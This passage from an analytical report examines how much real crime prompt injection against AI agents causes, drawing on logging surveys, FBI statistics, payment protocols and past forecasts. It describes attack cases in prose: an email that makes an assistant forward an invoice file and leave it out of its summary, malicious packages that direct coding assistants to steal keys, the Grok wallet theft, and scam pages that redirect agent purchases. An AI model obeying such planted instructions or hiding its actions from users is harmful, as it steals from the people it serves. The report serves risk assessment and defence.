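Keeping quiet hadn't protected Cline's users either, because the company acted only after Khan published. A researcher who promises never to publish gives up the best way to make a slow vendor act.

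### Patching or lack of interest?

Products that stay vulnerable after publication can help distinguish these explanations. Criminals should attack such products if patches are what stops them elsewhere, but if they aren't interested, they should attack unpatched products little more often than patched ones.

Cline is the clearest case of an attack after an incomplete fix, since the attacker used a token that the company had failed to cancel. But the tampering with Cline's builds began before Khan's post, so the case isn't evidence that criminals learn from publication. The attacker was probably exploiting the delay in fixing a privately reported flaw, and may not have used prompt injection.

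Other gaps in patching led to no known thefts. Rehberger's way around the Grok change still worked after xAI closed his report. When BioShocking, the attack disguised as a puzzle, became public in July 2026, only one of the six affected products had a fix. The encrypted-instruction attack on Grok also still worked after it became public.

These cases are weak evidence that criminals lack interest. Stolen chat messages are hard to sell, so a thief might ignore a working leak in Grok but still use one that exposed passwords. BioShocking did expose credentials, but only if the user asked an agent to play the attacker's game. Victims of any of these attacks might also never notice them.

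Google found that published techniques seldom reappear on the web, but this is evidence of low criminal interest only for techniques that still worked somewhere when Google searched. Attackers keep trying old flaws in ordinary software because some owners haven't installed the update. A central fix protects every user at once, so even an interested criminal has little reason to copy the attack afterward.

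Vendors could run a better test using their own records. Microsoft, for example, knows what the EchoLeak emails looked like and when its fix took effect. With customers' permission, it could search their mail for similar messages sent by anyone besides Aim Labs before or after May 2025. Many failed attempts after the fix would suggest that the patch had stopped real criminals, while finding no such messages at all would suggest that few had been trying that method.

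## How much prompt injection crime may go unseen

The known cases are the ones that somebody noticed, traced to an AI system and made public. If most victims never get that far, the gap between demonstrations and crimes is partly an illusion. Crimes could drop out of sight at any of four steps:

1. The attack leaves little trace.
2. Nobody records the trace it does leave.
3. The victim doesn't recognize it as prompt injection.
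4. The victim recognizes it but doesn't report it.

If half of the remaining cases disappeared at each of the four steps, only one in sixteen would become public. The Grok theft is the only documented case with a known loss of money, so even that rate would imply only about sixteen such thefts. Unseen crime could explain most of the gap between demonstrations and criminal use only if a far smaller share of cases became public.

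### One stolen invoice file

Suppose the bookkeeper at a roofing firm has an AI assistant that can read email, search the firm's files and send messages. The bookkeeper asks it to summarize the morning's email. One message contains hidden instructions to forward the file of unpaid invoices to an outside address and not mention doing so in the summary. The assistant follows them.

| Record | What it would contain | What it would reveal |
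|---|---|---|
| Sign-in log | The bookkeeper's usual login | Nothing unusual |
| Antivirus log | Nothing, because no malicious program ran | Nothing |
| Email server log | A message from the bookkeeper's account with the invoice file attached | The file left the firm, but a person could have sent it |
| Log of the assistant's tool use | A file search, then an email to the outside address | The assistant sent the file, but not why |
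| The bookkeeper's request | "Summarize this morning's email" | Nobody asked the assistant to send anything |
| The model's full input | The thief's email, including the hidden text | The instruction that the assistant apparently followed |

The first step of the argument is weak, because an injected instruction has to pass through the model's input, and anyone who saves that input also saves the instruction. A firm with all six records could therefore reconstruct the theft fairly easily, but a firm with only the first three would see a bookkeeper emailing a file.

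In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) used saved logs of AI agents in a simulated bank to examine what such records can prove. One agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it. The tool log shows that the number was in the bill before the payment, but only the user's request would show whether the user had typed the same number.

The agent had also noted that it based the payment on "in-3", its own label for one of its inputs. An investigator can't tell which document that was without a list matching the labels to documents. Yun and colleagues had Anthropic's Sonnet model act as the investigator and gave it logs without the list. In 26 of the 28 cases that depended on the missing list, Sonnet made a claim that the evidence didn't support. It was right in 22 of them, but only by guessing. A company that asks an AI model to read its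 logs could therefore blame the wrong email.

Even good logs are not enough to settle every case. In the simulated bank, fixed rules about what the user had authorized left 277 of the 694 completed runs unresolved, including 21 of the 48 in which nobody had planted an attack.

### What companies record

Most of the evidence on companies' logs comes from surveys, and sellers of related products paid for several of them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran one for Aembit, one for Strata Identity and one with Token Security. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* covers the Aembit survey, and Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) gives more of its results. *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* describes the Strata Identity survey of 285 professionals. The Alliance reports the Token Security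 survey in *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026). TrueFoundry surveyed more than 200 AI leaders at large companies, according to TechIntelPro's *TrueFoundry* (2026).

| Company behind the survey | What it sells | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Aembit | Access controls for software and AI agents | More than two-thirds of organizations can't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's; 31% let agents use a human user's identity |
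| Strata Identity | Software for managing digital identities | 31% can trace an action to an agent afterwards; 21% keep a register that lets them do so in real time |
| Token Security | Security for the accounts that software and agents use | 68% claim high visibility of their agents, but 65% had an agent security incident in the past year |
| TrueFoundry | Systems for running AI in companies | 76% lack unified logging across models and agents |

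These companies benefit from alarming answers, some of which are less alarming than they sound. For example, a company without unified logging may still keep complete logs in several separate places. In other figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, only 28% of organizations can reliably trace agents' actions everywhere, but another 46% can do so in some places. Only 19% had neither of the two kinds of monitoring the Alliance listed, though 17% were unsure.

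These figures don't show how many companies keep the model's full input, which the roofing firm would need. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) recommends treating prompts as an important security log, which suggests that many companies don't yet. IDC (2026), a market research company, states that there is often no record of what an agent did.

Companies also delete logs. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that some intruders using malware on network equipment stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. Kutscher warns that a company keeping logs for the usual 90 days can't find out how such an intruder got in. If the roofing firm discovered its loss after six months, the thief's hidden text might survive only in the original email, and the thief could have used that text to make the assistant delete the email.

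The second step is the best supported of the four. Many companies probably couldn't prove a prompt injection today, even if they suspected one.

### Victims who don't know and victims who don't tell

IBM's *13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications* (2025) found that another 8% didn't know whether they had been breached in this way. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and found that 31% didn't know whether they had suffered an AI breach in the past year. Organizations that don't know may not have been attacked, so neither figure is an estimate of hidden crime.

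A victim may also notice a theft without recording prompt injection as a cause. In the SANDWORM_MODE campaign, attackers published at least 19 software packages with names resembling those of real programming tools. Sophos reports that the packages installed a server that the programmer's AI assistant could use, along with injected instructions that made the assistant collect login keys and send them out. A victim who found the package would probably record only a malicious download. That would be partly correct, because the attackers were already running software on the computer. Sophos doesn't say how many victims there were.

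In HiddenLayer's survey, 53% of respondents admitted not reporting a breach because they feared a backlash. But many victims of older crimes don't report them either. AARP, which represents older Americans, believes that reported fraud losses are only a fraction of the true total for this reason. Underreporting can explain why prompt injection looks rarer than phishing only if its victims report it less often than phishing victims do, and no survey has compared the two reporting rates.

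#### IBM's $5.89 million average

The best evidence that expensive cases go unseen comes from IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organizations that had data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. About one in five reported an attack on its AI models or applications. Incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million.

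One in five is about 120 organizations. If only ten of them had suffered a prompt injection, the total cost would be about $59 million, roughly 300 times the highest estimate for the Grok theft. But most of that wouldn't be stolen money, because IBM also counts costs such as lost business and the breach investigation.

The article doesn't say how many incidents the average is based on, so it might be only a few. It also doesn't name any victims or describe any payloads. IBM found that many attacks on AI systems began with familiar problems such as vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services, so some of the "prompt injection" cases may have been ordinary break-ins. IBM also sells security products. Its figure is a good reason to suspect that the public record is incomplete, but people outside the study can't check the cases behind it.

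### Where a report would go

If the roofing firm discovered the theft and reported it to the FBI, the published statistics still wouldn't show a prompt injection. The FBI added an "AI Related" label to its 2025 figures, covering 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. It applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI, and says labels of this kind record the medium or tool that helped a criminal commit the crime. The figures have no separate label for attacks on AI systems.

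Each complaint also has a single crime type, and no type covers attacks on AI systems. The roofing firm's complaint might go under data breach, where the FBI lists 60 AI-related complaints and $4.3 million in losses. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses. The FBI's figures don't show how many of the 60 data breach complaints, if any, involved prompt injection.

If the thief used the stolen invoices to pose as a supplier and got the bookkeeper to send $20,000 to the wrong account, the firm would probably report business email fraud. The FBI lists 135 AI-related complaints of that type, with losses of $30 million, and mentions chatbot-written emails and cloned voices when explaining the category. The injection that supplied the invoices would not appear in the statistics.

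The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. Its rows total 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, leaving almost 8,900 complaints and $95 million unexplained. The label depends on victims mentioning AI. According to Shadow AI Watch, the FBI told The Register that it identifies these complaints from victims' statements and keywords, and that the true number could be higher. The $893 million is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for losses from prompt injection.

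#### Breach reports and incident databases

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches from almost a hundred contributors. It sorts attackers' actions into seven categories, including malware, hacking and "social", which means influencing people. An email that misleads an AI assistant doesn't clearly belong in any of them, because it deceives no person and may involve no break-in, so different contributors could file the same attack under different categories. The report's main findings about AI concern attackers who use AI and employees who use unapproved AI services.

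The newest of these breaches is from November 2025, and the FBI's complaint data end with that year. Both sets of figures therefore predate the Cline break-in and the Grok theft, the two best-documented cases with victims.

Public AI incident databases are more current, but they rely on published stories. The OECD monitor's entry on the Grok theft, for example, links to news articles. It classifies the incident by industry, type of harm and the AI system's task, but the attack method appears only in the description. If the roofing firm never told a journalist about its missing file, the monitor would have no article on which to base an entry.

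#### Legal duties to report

The law requires some victims to report incidents. ComplexDiscovery lists the US Securities and Exchange Commission's four-day disclosure rule, the US rules on breaches of health information, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial companies. Under the SEC rule, the four days begin when a listed company decides that an incident would matter to investors, not when the attack happens. The EU's general data protection law also requires organizations to report many breaches of personal data.

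These duties depend on the kind of company, the data and the harm. The three that ComplexDiscovery lists wouldn't apply to a privately held American roofing firm. A European firm might have to report the theft if the invoices named individual customers, but it could describe the incident as an email sent to the wrong address, and it would report nothing if it didn't know about the theft.

### Would large thefts stay hidden?

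If unrecognized crimes explained most of the gap between demonstrations and criminal use, thefts of money through prompt injection should be getting attributed to other causes. A firm that loses $20,000 this way will usually notice when its supplier asks for payment. The bookkeeper will deny having changed the account number, and the firm will want to know who did. It may blame a stolen password at first, but with enough victims, somebody should find the injected instructions.

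A rough calculation shows how many thefts could escape notice. If each theft independently has a chance q of becoming public with its cause correctly identified, the chance that n thefts all stay hidden is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table gives the largest n for which this chance is at least 5%.

| Chance that one theft becomes public | Thefts that could all stay hidden | Total at $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|
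| 5% | 58 | $1.2 million |
| 1% | 298 | $6 million |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | $60 million |

No public case involves a company's agent paying a thief's fake invoice. Nobody knows q, the chance that such a theft becomes public, but 1% seems low because banks, insurers and the agent's vendor may all investigate the missing money. At 1%, about 300 such thefts could have happened without one becoming public. Even if each theft were as large as the average business email fraud, the total would be around $37 million, less than 0.2% of the losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025.

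The calculation treats the thefts as independent, which they may not be. If one popular agent kept no useful logs, all the victims who used it could miss the cause. But the agent's vendor would receive all their complaints and might see the pattern.

Cryptocurrency is even harder to steal unnoticed, because the transfers are public. The blockchain doesn't show why an agent sent the money, so a victim could mistakenly blame a stolen key. But many large unexplained transfers from agents' wallets would attract attention.

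Professional investigators should also have come across prompt injection if it were a common way into companies. Mandiant spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025, and Kutscher concludes that this was not the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. Kutscher mentions prompt injection only as something Mandiant's own testers use on clients. The investigators noticed malware called QUIETVAULT running prompts through AI tools on infected computers, so they weren't ignoring such tools.

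That evidence is limited because Mandiant sees only breaches that somebody has noticed, and because agents had less access in 2025 than in 2026. Web crawls don't depend on victims noticing an attack, and they also found few payloads designed for theft, but they can't cover email.

### Crimes that could stay hidden

Copying data is much easier to hide than taking money, because the owner still has the file. In Mandiant's investigations, victims were the first to detect the breach 52% of the time and heard about it from someone else the rest of the time. Outsiders usually find out because the thief sells the data, publishes it or demands money, so a thief who only reads the roofing firm's invoices gives nobody a reason to investigate.

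When criminals steal data, the chance of discovery could plausibly be 0.1% or lower. Thousands of small document thefts could therefore have happened without any becoming publicly known as a prompt injection. Nobody can measure the chance of discovery for thefts that leave nothing missing, so the calculation sets no useful upper limit on their number. There is no evidence that so many have happened, but their absence from the record is only weak evidence that they haven't.

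Spies can take the most advantage of this because they don't need to sell what they steal. Mandiant found that espionage typically went undetected for 122 days, compared with 14 days for all its cases, and those figures exclude undiscovered operations. A dishonest competitor could also keep a theft quiet. An ordinary criminal has to turn the data into money, and an extortion demand reveals the theft, though not necessarily the method.

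Prompt injection could also go unseen in crimes that the statistics already count. If 1% of the business email frauds reported in 2025 had begun with an assistant leaking an invoice, that would have been about 250 cases and $30 million in losses. Finding them would change what we know about how those frauds began, but it wouldn't increase recorded fraud losses. Similarly, passwords that an injected agent gives away could be counted only as stolen credentials.

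Very small payments, such as $3 for a fake licence key, might also go unnoticed. But a scammer would need more than 333,000 payments of that size to make $1 million, and card companies and customers would have many chances to question them.

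## What changes when agents hold money, passwords and authority to act

A thief can steal little through a chatbot that can only write text. By the end of 2026, people could give an agent a payment card, a cryptocurrency wallet or a login to their employer's systems and leave it to work unattended. Money, credentials and autonomy each make prompt injection more profitable in a different way.

### What each addition does to the profit

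In the earlier profit formula, N is the number of reads, a is the share of those reads by agents able to carry out the payload's instructions, s is the success rate, m is the share of successes cashed out, and V is the value of one success.

Giving agents money raises a, because more of the agents that read a payload can pay. It also raises V and lets the attacker cash out faster. A thief who gets an agent to leak an invoice file still has to sell the file or use it in a second fraud, but one who gets an agent to send cryptocurrency already has the money. The attacker who emptied Grok's wallet through Bankrbot could sell the tokens at once.

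Credentials raise V by the value of whatever they give access to. The login to an empty mailbox is worth almost nothing, while the token stolen from Cline let someone install software on thousands of computers. An agent that can't make payments may still hold a password or an API key, so a payload written to steal credentials can have more potential victims than one written to steal money. Spending limits don't prevent this, because an agent that may spend no more than $50 can still give away a password worth far more.

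When an agent can act without approval, its owner loses the chance to stop a fraudulent payment, which can cancel out the benefit of a model that is harder to trick. Suppose a model follows hidden instructions to send money 2% of the time, but its owner must approve the payment, and nine owners in ten refuse. The attack then succeeds 0.2% of the time. If the owner switches to a model that follows such instructions only 0.2% of the time and, because it makes so few mistakes, lets it pay without approval, the attack still succeeds 0.2% of the time.

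An unattended agent may also read more pages that no person chose, which raises N. If it pays a thief while its owner is asleep, the thief has longer to move the money, which raises m.

### How an agent buys a pair of shoes

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for letting agents pay. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. If the user doesn't plan to be there for the purchase, it works roughly like this:

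1. The user describes the order, and the agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy.
2. The user approves the order on a screen that runs on ordinary code, not a language model, and confirms it with a fingerprint or something similar. This puts a digital signature on two documents called mandates. One contains the conditions for what the agent may buy, and the other contains the budget and the cards it may use.
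3. When the price drops, the shop sends the agent a signed copy of the cart. The agent signs a final version of both mandates that is valid only for that cart.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment against the budget. If the payment is within the limit, the company releases a credential for it. The card network may run the same check.
5. The shop checks the cart against the user's conditions, and its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this purchase.
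6. The agent and the companies involved receive signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The user sets the spending limit in step 2 and ordinary code enforces it in step 4, so a payload that fools the model can't raise it afterwards. Step 2 is also the only point where the scheme always requires the user's confirmation, though a bank can ask for another and a shop can bring the user back if the order is too vague. AP2 also has a mode in which the user is present, sees the finished cart and signs for that exact purchase.

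AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker, which is sensible if anyone can plant text for it to read. But prompt injection is still possible because the agent drafts the mandates that the user signs. A payload that the agent reads beforehand could make it propose an inflated budget, such as $900, and the user would have to notice before signing.

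A bigger problem is that the shop is responsible for checking what is in the cart, and the shop may belong to a scammer. Suppose a scam page persuades the agent to buy a worthless licence key for $90 instead of the shoes. The scammer would skip the check in step 5. If the payment mandate limited only the amount and the card, the purchase would pass step 4 too. The signed records would later show that the user had asked for shoes, which should help them get a refund, but the records wouldn't have prevented the payment.

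### Ways for an agent to spend money

Few agent purchases seem to go through a scheme like this. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026) covers orders that AI agents placed with shops that use Forter's fraud-prevention service. In the week of November 23, Meta's Muse, which came out only in September, placed 53% of these orders, Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%.

Muse and Grok fill in the forms on a shop's ordinary web pages, as a person would. ChatGPT and Google's agent use commerce protocols, in which the shop gives the agent a checkout made for agents. The share of agent orders placed through ordinary pages rose from 15% in early September to 80% by late November. AP2 works inside a commerce protocol, so its checks don't cover an agent that fills in forms. Google designed AP2 to work with its own commerce protocol, and the Google agent that uses that protocol placed 2% of the orders.

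PYMNTS's *Visa, Mastercard, PayPal Fuel Agentic AI Commerce Boom* explains that Visa and Mastercard protect cards by giving the agent a token, a substitute number linked to the customer's card. Mastercard customers can also set conditions for the agent's purchases. According to Visa's *Agentic Commerce*, the company can restrict a token to one agent and one purpose. Unlike a stolen card number, such a token would be useless elsewhere to a thief who persuaded an agent to reveal it. It offers less protection against a thief who persuades the authorised agent to make a purchase the customer didn't want.

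Cryptocurrency tools give agents more direct control. OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* describes a product from March 2026 that lets agents make real transactions on more than 25 blockchains under rules the user sets. In August, the exchange Binance followed with Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a customer's account. Agent OS has no built-in loss limit, according to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade*. Customers can limit the damage by giving the agent a restricted subaccount. Both entries are AI-generated summaries that classify the products as hazards because nobody had reported harm from them.

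Software can also pay for things through x402, a method that makes payment part of a web request. A program requests data from a server, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed payment attached. Hodge (2026) points out in *Who's Actually Paying?* that no human reviews the payment at any stage. In practice, some wallets do require a person's approval, and CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* found that this step was still blocking fully automatic payments in May 2026.

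Some companies are trying to keep agents out. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents from its site. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes similar restrictions at three large American banks. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can share read-only data through approved services. Bank of America wants a person to approve any transfer out of an account, and JPMorgan Chase planned to block agents.

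CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal AI agents at work inside customers' accounts. An agent that uses its owner's password can do everything its owner can do there, without the narrow limits that a payment token would impose.

### How much agents spend

Agents' share of shopping was still tiny in late 2026. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) repeats a New York Times report that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same days in 2025. Stripe's head of economic research called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology" and was happy with its growth.

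Other companies published growth rates without the numbers behind them.

| What the figure covers | Published figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent orders through Stripe, Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026 | $20 million | Number of customers |
| Agent orders in Forter's network, November 26 to 30, 2026 | 197 times the 2025 peak season | Number of orders |
| Shopify's sales through AI agents, Black Friday 2026 | 3.3 times the year before | Dollar value |
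| x402 payments, May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | A reliable way to tell agents from other programs |
| Trust Wallet's kit and Binance's Agent OS | None | Users and amounts |

The Shopify figure comes from *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026), which notes that nobody has put a dollar value on these sales. The gap between 3.3 times and 197 times is probably because Forter counts only orders that an agent placed itself, and there were hardly any of those a year earlier. As late as December 2025, Visa announced that it and its partners had completed "hundreds" of agent transactions. It predicted millions of users for 2026, but the table has no figures for users.

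Forter's average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for purchases people made directly. If Stripe's orders were about the same size, its $20 million would be roughly 92,000 purchases. A hidden request for $200, the amount in the invented example, wouldn't look unusual next to an average of $218.

The x402 total greatly overstates what agents spend. Hodge, who works for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, removed suspicious traffic, including addresses' payments to themselves, which cut the total from $52.7 million to $25.6 million. Only 0.6% to 7.5% of the remainder, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months, looked like the work of agents. The rest could have come from ordinary scripts, which leave the same record on the blockchain. Hodge's tests count an agent that keeps paying one fixed price as a script, so they may miss some agents.

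Visa found that 28% of large merchants and 12% of smaller ones could accept payments from agents, but these figures are a poor guide to how often agents buy things, since a shop can have the system and never receive an order through it. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions.

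A scammer would need to know what share of a web page's visitors are agents able to pay, and none of these figures measures that. Stripe's 0.05% is a share of money spent, not of pages read. An agent might read fifty pages before it buys one pair of shoes, and any of those pages could contain a payload.

### The invented example with fifty times as many agents

In the earlier example, a page with a hidden request for $200 was read a million times. One read in a thousand was by an agent able to pay, 2% of those agents sent the money, and the scammer cashed out half of it, making $2,000. If 5% of reads were by agents able to pay and nothing else changed, the page would reach 50,000 such agents and 1,000 of them would send $200. The scammer would receive $200,000 and keep $100,000, which is more than the $56,500 that the invented phisher made from a million emails.

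If better defences then cut the success rate from 2% to 0.2%, 100 agents pay and the scammer keeps $10,000. That is still five times as much as in the original example, because there are fifty times as many agents.

| Reads by agents able to pay | Success rate | Payments | Scammer's income before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 20 | $2,000 |
| 5% | 2% | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| 5% | 0.2% | 100 | $10,000 |
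| 5% | 0.04% | 20 | $2,000 |

Greater reach can therefore offset better defence. To bring the scammer's income back down to $2,000, developers would have to cut the success rate to 0.04%, one-fiftieth of the original rate. Better defence may also increase reach. If safer agents led more people to trust them with transactions, more agents would have money, and each remaining weakness would be worth more to a thief.

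The average also hides differences between agents. Suppose a quarter of the 50,000 agents still obey the scammer's instructions 2% of the time and the rest obey 0.2% of the time. The scammer would receive 325 payments and keep $32,500, about three-quarters of it from the more vulnerable quarter. Improvements in the best models don't protect people whose agents run on other models.

### What six government agencies advise

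On April 30, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including CISA and the US National Security Agency, published joint advice on agents (NSA, 2026). Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

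It lists dozens of measures. The ones below bear most directly on theft, and each of them lowers some part of the profit formula.

| Advice | Effect on a thief's profit |
|---|---|
| Give each agent the least access its task requires | Fewer agents can do what a payload asks (a), and each success is worth less (V) |
| Replace long-lived passwords and keys with ones that expire when the job ends | The thief has little time to use or sell them (m) |
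| Require a person's approval before any high-impact action | Fewer attempts succeed (s) |
| Filter what the agent reads for injected instructions | Fewer attempts succeed (s) |
| Make it possible to reverse what the agent did | The thief keeps less (m) |

The agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decides, an attacker could use a prompt injection to try to convince it that a payment doesn't need approval.

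In one of the document's hypothetical examples, an agent handles a company's purchasing. To save time, the company gives it access to the financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments with the agent's privileges. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program with more authority than the person misusing it.

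The guidance mentions prompt injection several times, and one example is a phishing email that makes an email agent download malware, but it doesn't rank prompt injection above other risks. It also gives no estimate of how much any of the recommended measures would help. The agencies acknowledge that information about threats to agents is still developing, and that industry reports concentrate on people misusing AI platforms. Their advice rests on careful reasoning about what could go wrong rather than on a record of real thefts.

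Limiting what agents can see and do also makes them less useful. A purchasing agent that can't see the contracts and has to ask before paying saves its owner less work. The agencies accept this tradeoff, and tell organizations to prioritize containing risk and being able to undo mistakes over efficiency.

### Could refunds and spending limits keep theft unprofitable?

Agents with money may never become good targets, because card companies have dealt with new kinds of fraud before. People who bought stolen card numbers from Albert Gonzalez could copy the data onto the magnetic stripes of counterfeit cards. Banks then added chips to payment cards, and thieves couldn't make a working copy of a chip from stolen card data. Counterfeiting became much less profitable in shops that used the chips, although many thieves moved to online purchases, where the chip gave no protection.

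Small obstacles multiply together, just as the scammer's advantages do. In the version of the example where 5% of reads are by agents able to pay and defences hold the success rate to 0.2%, the scammer keeps $10,000. If owners require approval for payments above $50, the scammer has to ask for $50 and keeps $2,500. If banks and card companies also stop or recover enough payments that the scammer cashes out a tenth instead of half, the income falls to $500. That is a quarter of what the scammer made when only one read in a thousand was by an agent able to pay.

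Some of these protections already exist. Visa uses hundreds of signals to judge which of about 300 billion transactions a year are risky. According to PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale*, Mastercard keeps a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorized, and American Express has promised to back purchases made by registered agents. A scammer who takes cards also needs a merchant account, which a payment company can investigate and close.

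But a refund doesn't hurt a scammer who has already withdrawn the money. It only moves the loss from the customer to a bank or payment company. A refund lowers m only when somebody stops the payment in time. Refunds do give banks and payment companies a reason to look for fraud, because they may have to pay for it.

Some banks are moving that cost to customers. The Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) describes new terms at Citi that treat anything an outside agent does with a customer's account as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports the same position at other large banks. The terms may discourage people from giving agents their passwords, which would keep a low. They also give banks less reason to try to recover stolen money when customers share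 their passwords anyway. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect such transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law, so the terms may not be enforceable.

Visa acknowledges that it isn't obvious who should be responsible if a malicious prompt redirects an agent's spending, whether the user, the agent's operator, the model's developer or the merchant. The time limits and evidence rules for disputing a payment are designed for a single, clear order placed at human speed, not for an agent that makes thousands of purchases an hour.

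These protections are weakest for cryptocurrency, where payments don't go through a bank. Hodge notes that x402 payments are too small to trigger most checks on value and too frequent for checks designed around people. Thieves may therefore prefer to target agents that pay this way, much as card thieves moved online. So far there is little to steal. The agents Hodge could identify on x402 moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in total, less than a fifth of what a criminal might keep from one average business email fraud. Accounts connected to Agent OS could hold far more, but nobody outside Binance knows how much.

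## Forecasts of mass exploitation and how they fared

Security experts have warned of a wave of prompt injection crime since 2023, when few agents had access to anything worth stealing. People can score a forecast only if it includes a checkable event and a deadline. A warning that a big theft will happen some day can't turn out wrong, so whoever gave it deserves little credit for accuracy if one does happen.

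### Warnings from 2023

In April 2023, several experts voiced their worries in MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster*. OpenAI had just announced that developers could connect ChatGPT to products that browse the web. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, expected "pretty much a disaster from a security and privacy perspective". Kai Greshake, who had helped introduce indirect prompt injection, thought chatbots could become far more powerful tools for scams. Greshake had used a hidden prompt to make Bing's chatbot pose as a Microsoft employee selling discounted products and try to get the user's card details.

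Tramèr gave no date and didn't define a disaster. If a disaster means large thefts from users, none were on the public record by December 2026. But the prediction came true long ago if a long run of leaks that researchers found and vendors had to fix is enough.

The same month, Willison predicted that website owners would "very quickly" start writing text for AI search tools, such as a hidden request to call their product better than a competitor's. By 2024, Kaspersky had found companies asking chatbots to recommend their products. Willison also expected attackers to find a way past any defence that worked only 95% of the time. Researchers have repeatedly done so, but criminals rarely have.

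The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued its own warning in 2023. Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack* repeats the agency's example of a bank whose AI assistant can move money. A thief sends a customer a transaction request with instructions for the assistant in the reference line. When the customer asks whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads the reference and sends their money to the thief. No public case matches this, but the agency said only that an attacker might be able to do it, and did not predict that it would happen by a certain date.

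The magazine itself expected prompt injection to become a major category of security flaw, and it did. David C notes that OWASP, an organization that ranks software security risks, puts it first among attacks on language-model applications. The early predictions about flaws and hidden advertising were largely accurate, while those about serious crime mostly did not specify when it would happen.

### Willison's "Challenger disaster"

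In September 2025, The Economist reported that Willison thought it was only a matter of time before something expensive happened. His remark that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way was still true in December 2026. The Grok theft, the largest known, took at most $200,000.

In January 2026, Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within one year (*LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, 2026). The name comes from the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, and from an essay by Johann Rehberger about people who get used to unsafe habits because nothing bad has happened yet. Willison admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that he had been wrong each time.

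Willison didn't say how much damage would count, but did describe the worst version, in which a prompt injection worm infects programmers' computers and adds itself to the software packages they publish. In September, Mandiant (2026) reported a break-in that looks a lot like this:

1. An attacker got into a software company and took over a developer's session with an AI coding assistant.
2. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned.
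3. The package installed an infostealer, and the attacker collected access tokens.
4. The attacker released a worm called Shai-Hulud, which spread through about 100 of the company's code repositories and stole secrets and source code.
5. The attacker also poisoned one of the company's official packages, and another employee installed it.

On the published facts, the attacker misused the AI assistant after taking over the session. Mandiant's account includes a worm and poisoned packages, but no text that the assistant wrongly treated as an instruction.

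Willison has judged the prediction strictly. On May 20, Willison (2026) wrote that the disaster still hadn't happened, so the break-in at Cline, the subject of a March post, evidently wasn't bad enough to count. In August, Willison hoped to be proved wrong by the end of the year, and with about a month left, that looks likely.

### Google's forecast and the NCSC's comparison

Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026*, released on November 4, 2025, was bolder. It predicts a significant rise in prompt injection throughout 2026, with attackers moving "from proof-of-concept exploits to large-scale data exfiltration and sabotage campaigns". Exfiltration means getting data out of a victim's systems. The same page predicts that security researchers may begin to discuss prompt injection more, which would have happened regardless of what criminals did. Google's announcement of the report, *Preparing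 for Threats to Come* (Greenberg, 2025), repeated the prediction of a rise in targeted attacks but omitted the large-scale campaigns.

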